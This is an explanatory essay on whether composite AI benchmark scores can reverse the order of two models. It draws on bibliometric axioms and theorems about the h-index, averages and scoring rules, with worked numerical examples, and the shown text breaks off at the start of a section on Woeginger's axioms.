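# Can composite AI scores reverse the order of two models, as the h-index does with scientists? Aggregation rules and their axioms

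## How the h-index and composite AI scores turn many results into one number

A composite index combines many separate measurements into one number, which people use to rank countries, scientists or AI models. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as standard in the social sciences and gives the United Nations' Human Development Index as an example. For AI models, the measurements are usually results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring procedure.

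Reducing many results to one number unavoidably loses information, and different ways of doing it produce different orders. A reversal is a more troubling case, in which two entries swap order because of something that arguably should not matter to the comparison, such as an identical addition to both records. Researchers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and citations, have analysed reversals closely for the h-index.

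### The h-index

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005) as a summary of a scientist's citation record. A scientist has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the other papers have no more than h each.

Suppose a hypothetical scientist has six papers with 12, 7, 5, 4, 2 and 0 citations. With the papers sorted from most to least cited, h is the last position at which a paper has at least as many citations as its position number. The fourth paper has 4 citations and the fifth has only 2, so h is 4. On a graph of citations against position, this is the point where the curve meets a 45-degree line.

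The top paper could go from 12 citations to 1,200 and h would still be 4. Hirsch wanted this, because a total citation count "may be inflated by a small number of 'big hits'". Twenty more uncited papers would also leave h at 4. The choice of citation threshold is harder to defend. *The inconsistency of the h-index* (Waltman and van Eck, 2011) points out that one could equally well require h papers with at least 2h citations each, which would give the scientist above a score of 2, and that changing the threshold can change the order of scientists. Hirsch himself warned that a single number gives only a rough approximation of a person's work.

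### The score matrix and the rules that work on it

Composite AI scores are computed from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats a ranking rule as a function that takes this matrix and returns an order of the models. Here is a small made-up example, with scores out of 100.

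| | Maths | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 52 |
| Model B | 60 | 56 | 58 |
| Model C | 40 | 60 | 50 |

A weighted average multiplies each benchmark score by that benchmark's weight and adds up the results. With equal weights, A gets 64, B gets 58 and C gets 50. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) calls averaging the prevailing approach in benchmarking. The Intelligence Index, published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, is a current example.

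A model's mean win rate is the share of its comparisons with other models, across all benchmarks, that it wins. Each model above has six comparisons. B wins four of them, A three and C two, so B now comes first. A's 30-point lead over B in maths counts as much as B's 6-point lead in coding. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call such rules ordinal because they use only the order of the models on each benchmark. They call rules that use the scores themselves cardinal. The Borda count, an old voting rule, is also ordinal. With n models, it gives n − 1 points for first place on a benchmark, n − 2 for second, and so on down to zero. When there are no ties, it orders the models exactly as mean win rate does.

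A fitted scale gives each model a single ability number, estimated statistically together with the difficulty of each benchmark. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) built one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to compare models that had not all been tested on the same benchmarks. The research organisation Epoch AI applies the method to 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index.

The last kind of rule sets a threshold success rate and reports how hard tasks can get before the model falls below it. The time horizon is one such score, with difficulty measured by how long a task takes a human. The h-index is similar because it is also the point where a curve crosses a line, but its line rises with the number of papers, while the success-rate line is flat.

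### Four tests of a rule

The argument over these rules turns largely on four requirements.

| Test | Requirement | What sets off a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Common-addition independence | Giving two entries the same new result never changes their order | A result that both entries gain |
| Part-whole consistency | An entry that ranks higher on each part of the record also ranks higher on the whole | Merging the parts |
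| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) | The order of two models depends only on how those two compare, not on which other models are listed | Another model joining or leaving the list |
| Rescaling invariance | Changing the unit or zero point of one benchmark does not change the overall ranking | A different way of writing down the same results |

The h-index is notorious among theorists for failing a test called common-addition independence. Bouyssou and Marchant (2011), in *Ranking scientists and departments in a consistent manner*, describe two scientists who each publish two more papers with five citations apiece; whichever of them was ahead before should still be ahead. The average passes this test. If A and B in the matrix above both score 70 on a fourth benchmark, their totals go from 192 and 174 to 262 and 244, so the gap stays at 18 and the average still ranks A above B.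 Bibliometric papers call this property independence or, confusingly, consistency.

Part-whole consistency requires that a ranking which holds on every part of a record also hold on the whole. If one model ranks above another on ten coding benchmarks and also on ten science benchmarks, it should rank above it on all twenty. Bouyssou and Marchant state the original version for two university departments of equal size, requiring that the first department outrank the second if each scientist in the first outranks a counterpart in the second. Rankings can satisfy this property and still violate common-addition independence. For example, a university could rank its scientists by h-index and its departments by the sum of their members' h-indices. The department ranking would always be consistent with the ranking of scientists, since larger terms make a larger sum, but the ranking of scientists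 would still violate common-addition independence.

A ranking in *Beyond Arrow*, by Gordienko and colleagues, violated independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). They took 15 models' results on the world history questions of MMLU, a large multi-subject exam, and averaged each model's rank on accuracy, response time and answer length. (The columns here are three measurements on one dataset, but the arithmetic is the same.) Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. Then they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, slower than GPT-3.5 and faster than Claude-3-Opus. Claude-3-Opus lost a place on response time and GPT-3.5 did not, and GPT-3.5 ranked above Claude-3-Opus in the new ranking. An index that uses only an entry's own results, with weights fixed beforehand, cannot reverse the order of two entries when a third is added. The plain average and the h-index are both indexes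 of this kind.

The average violates rescaling invariance. If the maths scores in the matrix are recorded out of 20 instead of 100, A's 90 becomes 18 and B's 60 becomes 12. The totals are then 120 for A and 126 for B, so B moves ahead although neither model's performance has changed. Adding a constant to every maths score would not affect the order. The choice of unit matters in practice because some benchmarks report a rating with no natural maximum, and someone has to choose how to convert it before averaging. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* contains one such conversion. Mean win rate satisfies rescaling invariance because a change of unit doesn't alter the order of the models on each benchmark.

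A claim that a ranking reverses is incomplete until it names the change that reverses it. If models are ranked by their average score, adding other models never changes the order of A and B, but changing the unit of one benchmark can. If they are ranked by mean win rate, adding models can change the order, but changing a unit cannot. A part-whole reversal is different because neither entry changes and the two conflicting orders exist at the same time.

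### Axioms and characterisation theorems

In this literature, an axiom is a requirement that a rule must meet for every possible record, not only the records at hand. The four tests are axioms, so a single counterexample, however artificial, is enough to show that a rule violates one of them. How often such violations occur in practice is a separate, empirical question.

An axiom is useful only if people can judge it before they know which index it will lead to. In *An axiomatic approach to bibliometric rankings and indices*, Bouyssou and Marchant (2014) make this objection to Woeginger's earlier treatment of the h-index. Under one of Woeginger's axioms, a scientist whose index is f should keep the same index after publishing a paper with f citations. Bouyssou and Marchant imagine asking a university president who wants help choosing an index. The president can say whether more citations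 should always help, but can't judge the axiom about f citations without knowing what f stands for, which might be a number of papers or the logarithm of a citation count.

A characterisation theorem identifies exactly which rules meet a given set of axioms. Marchant (2008), in *Score-based bibliometric rankings of authors*, describes the aim as finding a few properties that a ranking satisfies and no other ranking does. Marchant's own theorem characterises a family of rankings called scoring rules, which give each item a value and add the values up. It considers only rankings that do not declare everybody equal and in which extra citations never harm a scientist with a single paper. Among these, the scoring rules are exactly the rankings that satisfy both common-addition independence and Archimedeanness, which requires that any advantage, repeated often enough, eventually outweighs any fixed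 deficit. The number of papers and the total number of citations are both scoring rules, so choosing between them requires further axioms. Sometimes no rule meets all the axioms, and the result is an impossibility theorem. The best-known example is the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem about combining several rankings into one.

A characterisation theorem turns a choice between formulas into a choice between requirements, which still depends on what the ranking is for. Characterising an index therefore does not endorse it. In *An interpretable axiomatization of the Hirsch-index*, Bouyssou and Marchant counted six characterisations of the h-index by other researchers before offering their own. Marchant writes that there is no right ranking, and compares a department of 50 people with 2,000 citations to one of 5 people with 250. A scientific society that wants to judge merit may prefer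 the small department, which has 50 citations per person against 40. A doctoral student who wants opportunities may reasonably prefer the large one.

### Where the analogy with scientists breaks down

It is tempting to take the theorems about citation records and read "model" for "scientist" and "benchmark" for "paper". This works only in part.

These theories treat papers as interchangeable. In Bouyssou and Marchant's 2011 model, a scientist is a count of papers at each number of citations. For example, one uncited paper, two cited once and two cited four times make a complete description. Marchant's version also records the journal and the number of coauthors, though Marchant concedes that real papers differ in other ways. With AI models, it matters which benchmark a score comes from. If A's maths and coding scores changed places, A would have the same three numbers and the same equal-weight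 average, but its wins would go up from three to four. "The same new result" for two models therefore has to mean the same score on the same benchmark. Citations come in a single unit, and a scoring rule for scientists can use one table of values by citation count for all papers. A scoring rule for models needs a separate table for each benchmark, because a score of 80 in law need not be worth the same as a score of 80 in maths.

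Scientists also have different numbers of papers, while evaluators often run every model on the same list of benchmarks. If two models have the same number of results, their order by average is the same as their order by total, so adding the same results to both cannot reverse it. If the numbers differ, adding the same results to both can reverse their order by average. Waltman and van Eck give the example of one journal with five papers cited six times each and another with twenty papers cited five times each. When both publish five more papers that nobody cites, the first journal's average falls from six to three and the second's from five to four, which puts the second journal ahead.

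They call this reversal completely legitimate, because the average is meant to measure impact per paper, and a larger journal's average should move less when a few papers are added. They think it is wrong to judge an average by requirements meant for totals. It is less clear that this defense works for AI models. Suppose one model has five benchmark results averaging 60, another has twenty averaging 50, and both then score zero on five new benchmarks. The averages become 30 and 40, which reverses the order. But a journal's average covers its whole output, whereas a model's scores are often missing only because nobody ran the tests, and it seems odd for the order to depend on that.

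Gaps of this kind are common. Even after dropping every model with three or fewer results, Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, out of a possible 6,802. Gaps can also break part-whole consistency. In another constructed case, model P scores 90 on one easy benchmark and 50 on each of nine hard ones, while model Q scores 80 on each of nine easy benchmarks and 40 on one hard one. P has the higher average on both the easy and the hard benchmarks, but over all ten results Q averages 76 and P averages 54.

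Finally, the h-index grows with output and, as Hirsch notes, can never fall over time, whereas a model's average falls whenever it takes a test that is harder for it than the earlier ones. Much of the theory assumes this kind of growth. In their 2014 paper, Bouyssou and Marchant require that an extra paper, even an uncited one, never lowers a scientist's position, and they set aside indices of average impact for that reason. Their theorems therefore do not apply directly to an average benchmark score. Carrying one over means replacing "a scientist publishes another paper" with "the evaluators add another benchmark and run every model on it". Results about totals then largely hold for averages if every model has a score on every benchmark, because the total and the average give the same order, but not if four in five scores are missing.

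## The view that the same addition must never change the order

In papers published from 2008 to 2011, Waltman and van Eck, Marchant, and Bouyssou and Marchant argued that an index of a scientist's total achievement should satisfy common-addition independence. If two scientists gain the same new paper, whoever was ahead should stay ahead. This is a weak requirement, since an index can meet it whether or not it ranks one famous paper above ten solid ones, and whether or not it counts uncited work.

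### Three reversals of the h-index

Waltman and van Eck's first example compares two scientists at the same university. After five years, X has nine papers with 12 citations each and three with 4, for an h-index of 9. Y has seven papers with 15 citations each and three with 5, for an h-index of 7. Over the next five years, each scientist repeats their own record, and for simplicity the old papers gain no further citations. X now has eighteen papers with 12 citations each and six with 4, for an h-index of 12. Y has fourteen with 15 and six with 5, for an h-index of 14, and so has overtaken X. Their total citations are equal at both points, at 120 each after five years and 240 each after ten.

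In the second example, X has five papers with 5 citations each and two with 2, while Y has four with 6 and three with 3. Their h-indices are 5 and 4. They then write two papers together, and each receives eight citations. The article later gives this number as six, apparently a misprint, but the outcome is the same. X now has only two papers with six or more citations, so X's h-index stays at 5. Y has six such papers, so Y's h-index rises to 6 and Y moves ahead of X.

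The third example compares research groups of two. Each member of group X has seven papers with 9 citations each, which gives an h-index of 7. Each member of group Y has six papers with 10 citations each, which gives an h-index of 6. When the members' papers are pooled, group X has fourteen papers with 9 citations each and an h-index of 9, while group Y has twelve papers with 10 citations each and an h-index of 10. Group Y therefore ranks above group X, even though its members rank lower individually.

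All of these cases start from fairly close scores, but the order can also reverse when the gap is wide. Waltman and van Eck (2009) had already given an example in *A Taxonomy of Bibliometric Performance Indicators Based on the Property of Consistency*. In one group, five researchers each have five papers with 5 citations per paper, so each researcher has an h-index of 5. In the other, five researchers each have two papers with 10 citations per paper, so each has an h-index of 2. Taken as a whole, the first group has an h-index of 5 and the second has an h-index of 10.

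An index that satisfies common-addition independence passes the tests in all three examples. Suppose X ranks at least as high as Y. Adding a copy of X's record to both means that X + X ranks at least as high as Y + X. Adding a copy of Y's record instead means that X + Y ranks at least as high as Y + Y. So X + X ranks at least as high as Y + Y, and doubling both records cannot reverse the order. The same two steps work for groups if the index applies to their pooled papers, because replacing the two members of the better group one at a time with their counterparts in the other group never raises the group's rank.

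The h-index violates even a weaker requirement, under which the same addition may turn a lead into a tie but not into a deficit. *An axiomatic characterization of the ranking based on the h-index* (Marchant, 2008) gives an example. One scientist has four papers with 4 citations each and another has three papers with 6 citations each, so their h-indices are 4 and 3. When both add three papers with 6 citations each, their h-indices become 4 and 6. Some other indices violate the full requirement but satisfy the weaker one. If scientists are ranked by their most cited paper, two people whose best papers have 10 and 8 citations tie when both publish one with 20, but no shared addition can reverse their order.

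### Why variants of the h-index fail too

A 2011 survey listed 37 variants of the h-index. Most try to fix a particular fault, such as how little credit the index gives to very highly cited papers. Waltman and van Eck consider inconsistency a deeper problem than these faults, because no adjustment within the h-index framework removes it.

The same addition can change the order because the number of citations a paper needs in order to count rises with the h-index. A paper with five citations can help to raise a scientist's index from 4 to 5, but it does nothing for a scientist whose index is 20. The effect of a new paper therefore depends on what else is in the record. In the first example, X's index could never pass 12 if X continued at the same rate, because none of X's papers has more than 12 citations. The limit for Y is 15. X led early on by having more papers, and lost that lead once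 citations per paper held X's index back.

The g-index, a popular variant of the h-index, gives more credit to highly cited papers. It is the largest number g for which the g most cited papers have at least g² citations between them. Suppose scientist P has five papers with 5 citations each, for a total of 25 and a g-index of 5. Scientist Q has four papers with 6 citations each, for a total of 24, one short of the 25 needed for a g-index of 5, so Q's is 4. Both then publish two papers with 6 citations each. Q's six papers now have 36 citations, the number needed for a g-index of 6, so Q overtakes P, who stays at 5 because P's six most cited papers have only 32. The order can still reverse because, although the g-index counts citations above the threshold, the total it requires rises with the index.

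Other variants change how fast the threshold rises. The h(2)-index requires k papers with at least k² citations each, and the w-index requires k papers with at least 10k each. Waltman and van Eck list both as inconsistent. The h-index measures the largest square that fits under the citation curve, and a more recent proposal uses the largest rectangle instead. Levene, Fenner and Bar-Ilan (2019), in *Characterisation of the χ-index and the rec-index*, note that this fixes one defect of the h-index, since multiplying everyone's citations by the same number no longer changes the ranking. The rectangle-based index still violates common-addition independence.

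An index without a moving threshold can also reverse the order of two scientists. Suppose a university adds up the citations of each scientist's two best papers. A scientist with papers of 10 and 2 citations has 12, and a colleague with two papers of 7 has 14. Both then publish a paper with 8 citations. The first scientist now has 18 and the second has 15, because the new paper replaced a paper with 2 citations in the first scientist's total and a paper with 7 in the second's.

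### Why independence leads to addition

If the value of a paper may not depend on the rest of the record, the natural thing to do is to give each paper a fixed value and add the values up. Marchant proved that, apart from some exotic rankings, there is nothing else one can do. Write f and g for two records, f + p for the record f with one more paper p, and n·f for n copies of f. A ranking here must be complete, so that it compares any two records, and transitive. The theorem uses four axioms:

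- Non-Triviality: at least one record ranks strictly above another.
- Citations Do Not Harm: of two scientists with a single paper each, in the same journal and with the same number of coauthors, the one with more citations does not rank lower.
- Independence: f ranks at least as high as g if and only if f + p ranks at least as high as g + p, for every paper p.
- Archimedeanness: if f ranks strictly above g, then for any two records d and e there is a whole number n such that d + n·f ranks at least as high as e + n·g.

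A ranking satisfies all four exactly when it orders scientists by the sum of u over their papers, where u is some function that assigns a value to each kind of paper. This function never decreases as citations increase, and it is not zero everywhere.

Independence is a reason to score a record by adding up values for its papers. Suppose a scientist's record changes by replacing one paper with ten citations by two papers with four each. Under Independence, whether this is an improvement depends only on the papers swapped, so the answer is the same for a beginner as for a Nobel laureate. If the swap leaves one scientist's record equally good, it does so for every scientist, and so do ten such swaps. Papers therefore exchange at fixed rates, and the value of a record is the sum of the values of its papers.

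The formal proof is short because it uses a standard theorem from the theory of measurement, which also explains why lengths and weights can be represented by numbers that add. Records can be combined, as rods can be laid end to end. Independence ensures that adding the same record to two others preserves their order, and Archimedeanness ensures that no difference is infinitely small compared with another. The theorem then gives each record a number φ such that φ(f + g) = φ(f) + φ(g). Since every record is a combination of single papers, φ of the record is the sum of φ over its papers, and u is φ applied to one paper.

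Archimedeanness excludes rankings in which some advantages can never be made up. Marchant gives an example that compares two scientists at the highest citation count where they have different numbers of papers, and ranks whoever has more of them first. One paper with 100 citations then beats a thousand papers with 99. This ranking satisfies Independence, since identical new papers cancel, so it avoids reversals even though no sum of fixed finite values reproduces it. Waltman and van Eck mention such indicators in a footnote and don't think they are of much practical use, which seems fair for citations. The h-index also violates Archimedeanness. Suppose one scientist has three papers with 3 citations each, and another has one paper with 1 citation. If the first adds any number of papers with 1 citation, and the second adds twice as many with 2 citations each, the first scientist's h-index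 stays at 3 and the second's never exceeds 2.

A later correction to the theorem matters for AI models. Marchant's original statement allowed adding a constant to u. Bouyssou and Marchant pointed out that this is a mistake, and that only multiplying u by a positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. An extra point for every paper benefits scientists with more papers, though it would make no difference if everyone had the same number.

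### Departments and electorates

Someone who is not persuaded by the idea of identical additions may still think good departments should consist of good scientists. Bouyssou and Marchant derived independence from this view of departments and one further assumption, Totality, which requires two departments of equal size to tie if their pooled publication records are the same.

The example of the two joint papers illustrates their proof. Suppose one department consists of X's old record and Y's new record, with h-indices of 5 and 6, and another consists of Y's old record and X's new record, with h-indices of 4 and 5. The first department is better member by member, so it must rank first under part-whole consistency. But both departments contain the same papers (X's old seven, Y's old seven and the two joint papers with eight citations each), so they must rank equally under Totality. No ranking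 of departments can therefore satisfy both conditions if scientists are ranked by h-index, or by any other method that can reverse the order of two scientists when the same papers are added to both records.

The remaining option is to reject Totality. A university does this if it ranks departments by the sum of their members' h-indices, which gives these two departments 11 and 9. Bouyssou and Marchant accept that this is not unreasonable, since one might prefer a department in which good papers are spread evenly, or one with a single star. They also admit that they have no clear answer to why anyone should accept Totality, though all but three of the published department rankings they looked at satisfy it. Their result is best read as showing that one can have any two of part-whole consistency, indifference to who wrote what, and an index like h, but not all three.

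Given Totality and Archimedeanness, departments must be ranked by the total value of their papers if adding a member with no papers doesn't change a department's position. If cloning every member the same number of times doesn't change its position, they must be ranked by average value per scientist. Bouyssou and Marchant find neither condition more reasonable in general.

Voting theorists had reached a parallel result decades earlier, with ballots in place of papers. A positional scoring rule, such as the Borda count, gives candidates a fixed number of points for each position on a ballot and adds them up. John Smith in 1973 and Peyton Young in 1974 and 1975 characterised these rules. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024) gives the modern statement that a voting rule is a positional scoring rule if and only if it satisfies anonymity, neutrality, reinforcement and continuity. Anonymity and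 neutrality mean that the names of voters and of candidates don't matter. Reinforcement means that if two separate electorates have winners in common, exactly those candidates win when the ballots are combined. Continuity means that a large enough bloc of voters can always determine the result. According to *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules* (2017), Smith called this condition the Archimedean property. These conditions are similar to those of Marchant's theorem, which also include one about combining records and another that excludes infinitely large advantages.

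When AI models are ranked, benchmarks correspond to voters and models to candidates. Reinforcement then resembles part-whole consistency, because a model that wins on the coding benchmarks and on the science benchmarks should win on both together. Anonymity is harder to justify here, because it forbids giving one benchmark more weight than another. Smith and Young also assumed that each ballot is a ranking, which would discard the size of one model's lead over another on a benchmark. Myerson's *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption* removed that restriction and derived scoring rules from reinforcement, neutrality and a condition on overwhelming majorities.

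A rule can respect the merging of electorates without adding up points for each candidate. Kemeny's rule, which chooses the complete ranking that agrees best with the voters' pairwise preferences, satisfies reinforcement when the condition applies to complete rankings, but it is not a positional scoring rule. *Bivariate Scoring Rules* (Lederer 2024) places Kemeny's rule and the positional scoring rules in one larger family. To single out the positional rules, Lederer also requires that the remaining candidates keep their order when some are left out of the ranking but not out of the voters' ballots.

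### What is a paper worth?

Marchant's theorem restricts the form of an index but leaves the value function u open. Suppose scientist P has one paper with 100 citations, and Q has four papers with 30 each. The theorem doesn't determine which of them ranks higher, because that depends on u.

| Value of a paper with c citations | P | Q | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 100 | 120 | Q |
| 1 if c is at least 20, otherwise 0 | 1 | 4 | Q |
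| 1 if c is at least 50, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | P |
| Square root of c | 10 | 21.9 | Q |
| c squared | 10,000 | 3,600 | P |

All five rules satisfy common-addition independence. Whichever one we choose, no identical addition will change its verdict on P and Q.

Waltman and van Eck (2009), in *A simple alternative to the h-index*, recommend counting highly cited papers, as in the second and third rows. This count keeps what people like about the h-index, because it is easy to explain and is not much affected by one very highly cited paper or many uncited ones. Hirsch had rejected it because the threshold is arbitrary, and they reply that the h-index contains an equally arbitrary choice. The third row supports Hirsch's concern, since moving the threshold from 20 to 50 reverses P and Q. But the evaluator has to choose the threshold openly, and it stays the same when a scientist publishes more.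 For those who dislike the sudden jump at the threshold, Waltman and van Eck suggest a concave function such as the square root or the logarithm, under which each further citation adds less than the one before.

More axioms can narrow the choice. Marchant showed that the total number of citations is the only ranking that satisfies Independence and treats one more citation to a scientist's only paper as equal to adding a second paper with one citation. Replacing this second condition with two others gives the count of highly cited papers. These require that a paper is never worse than no paper, and that a scientist with only one paper can move up at most once as its citations grow. The last condition is an odd principle, but it might suit a funder that only wants to separate a few broad classes.

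Perry and Reny (2016), in *How To Count Citations If You Must*, go in the opposite direction and reward concentration. They object that the h-index ranks a researcher with ten papers of 10 citations above one with eight papers of 100. Their Euclidean index is the square root of the sum of squared citation counts, which gives these two researchers about 32 and 283. They prove that, up to transformations that leave the ranking unchanged, it is the only continuous index with five properties:

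- Monotonicity: adding a paper with sufficiently many citations never lowers the index.
- Independence: adding equally cited papers to two records doesn't change their order.
- Depth relevance: splitting papers into two, with their citations shared out, does not always help or leave the index unchanged.
- Scale invariance: multiplying every citation count in both records by the same positive number doesn't change their order.
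- Directional consistency: suppose two records tie, and over a year both gain the same citations, with equally many going to their most cited papers, equally many to their second most cited, and so on. If they still tie after that year, they go on tying for as long as both keep gaining at those rates.

In the proof, independence and continuity make the index a sum, by a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu. Scale invariance then forces the value of a paper to be a power of its citation count, depth relevance makes the exponent greater than one, and directional consistency fixes it at two. The last step is the least compelling, because few people have a view on whether tied records should remain tied under steady growth. Without directional consistency, any exponent greater than one would satisfy the other properties.

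People who all accept independence still disagree about depth relevance, and independence cannot settle the disagreement. If papers are scored by the square root of their citations, one paper with 100 citations scores 10, while two papers with 50 each score 14.1 together. A scientist could therefore gain simply by splitting results across more papers. With squares, the same split halves the score from 10,000 to 5,000, but a single highly cited paper can dominate a scientist's total, which Hirsch wanted to prevent.

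Perry and Reny also used real records to test how the h-index responds to changes of scale, rather than to common additions. In data on economists at the top 50 US universities, macroeconomists had about 1.8 times as many citations per paper as economists who study industrial organisation, so a fair comparison between the fields would divide the macroeconomists' citations by 1.8. For 60% of the macroeconomists, that division alone strictly reversed the order of at least one pair that included them, though many of the swaps were between people with similar h-indices. The Euclidean index also agreed better than the h-index with a ranking of the economists' departments. This is weak support for the Euclidean index, because a department's reputation is only a rough guide to the merit of any one member.

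### Totals and averages

The average number of citations per paper also violates common-addition independence, as the example of the two journals showed. If the requirement ruled out averages, it would rule out much of ordinary statistics. Waltman and van Eck defend averages by distinguishing two kinds of indicator. The requirement applies to size-dependent indicators, which measure the impact of a whole body of work and never fall when a paper is added. Size-independent indicators, such as the average, measure impact per paper, so duplicating every paper in a scientist's record leaves the value unchanged.

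Averages must still meet a version of the requirement, although exempting them from the full one could look like a way to save a favourite statistic. In the version given in *Towards a new crown indicator* (Waltman, van Eck and colleagues, 2010), adding the same paper to two equally large sets of papers must not change the order of their averages. This doesn't apply to the two journals, because one had five papers and the other had twenty.

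The old "crown indicator", which Waltman and colleagues' own institute in Leiden had used for more than a decade, fails this version of the requirement. It divided a group's total citations by the total expected for papers in the same fields. Suppose one set contains a single paper with 3 citations in a field that averages 1, and another contains a single paper with 12 citations in a field that averages 6. They score 3 and 2. Adding an uncited paper from a field that averages 2 to both sets changes the scores to 3/3 = 1 and 12/8 = 1.5, so the order reverses even though the sets are the same size. Dividing each paper's citations by its field's average and then averaging the ratios preserves the order here, with scores of 3 and 2 before the addition and 1.5 and 1 after it. Waltman and colleagues proved that this is the only consistent indicator that, for papers from a single field, equals average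 citations divided by the field's average. The institute decided to switch to it.

### Common additions to a benchmark list

Benchmark averages over a shared list cover equally large sets, so it is fair to hold them to this standard, and they meet it. Let A and B be two models' weighted averages over the old benchmarks, whose weights add up to W, and let both models score t on a new benchmark with weight v.

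The new averages are (WA + vt)/(W + v) and (WB + vt)/(W + v). Their difference is W(A − B)/(W + v), which has the same sign as A − B.

The lead shrinks, but the order cannot change. The same proof in reverse shows that the order also stays the same when a benchmark on which both models score equally is removed, such as one so easy that both get everything right. The proof requires both models to be tested on the same benchmarks. Comparing models tested on different benchmarks is a separate problem, which fitted scales are meant to solve.

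It also needs the old benchmarks to keep their weights relative to one another, and this condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose an index gives half its weight to maths and half to coding, averages the benchmarks within each category, and starts with one benchmark in each. Model A scores 80 in maths and 50 in coding, and model B scores 60 and 65, so A leads by 65 to 62.5. The evaluators then add a second maths benchmark, on which both models score 70. The maths averages become 75 and 65, and B now leads by 65 to 62.5. The order reversed because the first maths benchmark went from half of the index to a quarter while coding kept its half. The averages within each category are consistent, but the index built from them is consistent only if the evaluators let a category's weight grow with the number of benchmarks in it.

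An AI score modelled on the h-index can also reverse the order of two models when both add the same results. For example, a model's index could be the largest k for which it scores at least 10k% on k benchmarks. This index, constructed for illustration, is the w-index with percentages in place of citations. Model X scores 50% on five benchmarks and 20% on two. Model Y scores 60% on four and 30% on three. X's index is 5, because it has five results of at least 50%, and Y's is 4. The evaluators then add two benchmarks on which both models score 80%. X would need six results of at least 60% to move up and has only two, so it stays at 5. Y has exactly six, so it rises to 6 and overtakes X.

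The plain average puts Y ahead by 47.1 to 41.4 before the addition and by 54.4 to 50 after it. Someone who prefers X could instead count the benchmarks on which each model reaches a fixed threshold of 50. X then leads by five to four before the addition and by seven to six after it. Both rules are consistent, but they disagree about which model is better.

These examples treat benchmarks as interchangeable, as bibliometric theory treats papers. When each score belongs to a named benchmark, Marchant's theorem no longer applies, and we need the theorem that Perry and Reny borrowed from Debreu. Suppose each model is a list of scores, one for each of n benchmarks, and each score can take any value in some range. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and it must depend on at least three of the benchmarks. It must also be continuous, which means that a small enough change in the scores never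 removes a strict lead. Finally, if two models have equal scores on some of the benchmarks, replacing those shared scores with other shared scores must not change the models' order. Debreu proved in 1960 that any such ranking orders models by a sum u₁(s₁) + u₂(s₂) + … + uₙ(sₙ), where sᵢ is a model's score on benchmark i and uᵢ is some function for that benchmark.

Common-addition independence implies the last condition. If two models both score 40 in law, deleting law doesn't change their order, and neither does adding it back with both models at 80. In 1968 the economist Terence Gorman showed that one need not check every set of benchmarks. Under mild further conditions, it is enough that the trade-off between each benchmark and the next one on the list does not depend on the other scores.

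The functions are unique up to multiplying all of them by the same positive number and adding a separate constant to each. The constants don't affect the order of models, because every model has exactly one score on every benchmark, but they could affect the order of scientists, who can have different numbers of papers.

In a weighted average, each function is a straight line. A geometric mean of positive scores also qualifies, because it ranks models by the sum of the logarithms. So does a rule that counts 80 in law for more than 80 in maths. Ranking models by their lowest score or by their median is not additive. With the lowest score, a lead can become a tie if both models get the same score on a new benchmark and it is lower than all their old scores. With the median, the order can reverse. In a made-up example, one model scores 10, 60 and 70 and another scores 50, 55 and 90, so their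 medians are 60 and 55. If both then score 80 on two more benchmarks, the medians become 70 and 80.

Some additive rules lie outside the theorem because a small change in one score can make their result jump. One such rule counts the benchmarks on which a model scores above a threshold. Mean win rate is another, as long as the list of models stays the same, because two models with the same score on a new benchmark beat the same competitors there and so gain equally many wins.

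The drawback of an additive rule is that an improvement from 80 to 90 in law counts the same whether the model is excellent or very poor at maths. Anyone who thinks the value of a strength should depend on what accompanies it has to give up independence and accept that the same addition to two models will sometimes change their order, as defenders of the h-index do for scientists.

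## The view that reversals are the price of rewarding balance

Defenders of the h-index accept that making the same addition to two scientists' records can reverse their order, but think the index is still worth having. Hirsch wanted a number that neither a few big hits nor a long list of ignored papers could inflate, so a high score takes both many papers and many citations to each. In a 2007 follow-up, Hirsch reported that the h-index predicted scientists' later achievement better than total citations, citations per paper or number of papers did. That is a reason to use it in hiring, but it doesn't show that any particular reversal is right, since an index can predict well on average and still rank some pairs wrongly.

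Hirsch also wanted to compare careers of different lengths. Freixas, Hoerl and Zwicker (2023), in *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index*, set out the simple model behind this comparison, in which a scientist publishes p papers a year and each paper gains c citations every year from then on. The h-index then grows almost linearly, by about pc/(p + c) a year. With six papers a year and three citations per paper per year, it is 21 after ten years and 42 after twenty, while total citations rise from 990 to 3,780. Dividing the h-index by years of work therefore makes junior and senior scientists roughly comparable, which dividing total citations would not.

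This model is unrealistic, but it weakens one of the counterexamples by showing that the order eventually settles if rates stay constant. Waltman and van Eck's scientists X and Y each repeated their own record, and Y overtook X. If their old papers had kept gaining citations at the same rate, X would have led by 9 to 7 after five years, trailed by 12 to 14 after ten, and led again by 18 to 15 after fifteen.

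Waaijers (2011), in *Viva the h-index*, defends the original reversal, in which old papers gain nothing further. Waaijers describes the h-index as the smaller of two numbers: how many papers count towards it, and how many citations the least cited of those papers has. Early in a career the number of papers sets the limit, and later the citations do. Waaijers likes this, because we applaud a toddler for single steps but expect more of an adult. In the example with joint papers, Y's lead is temporary. If the two keep writing papers together that get eight citations each, they tie at 6 after six joint papers and at 8 after eight. (Waaijers puts the first tie two papers earlier, which seems to be a slip.)

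This view explains the reversals better than it justifies them. After ten years, X's index is 12 because X's papers have only 12 citations each, and Y's is 14 because Y has written only 14 good papers. The ranking therefore compares X's citations per paper with Y's number of papers.

### Woeginger's axioms

Gerhard Woeginger's 2008 characterisation of the h-index shows where the conflict with common-addition independence comes from. It covers indices that take whole-number values, give zero to a scientist without citations, and never fall when a scientist gains papers or citations. Write f for the scientist's current index. There are three axioms:

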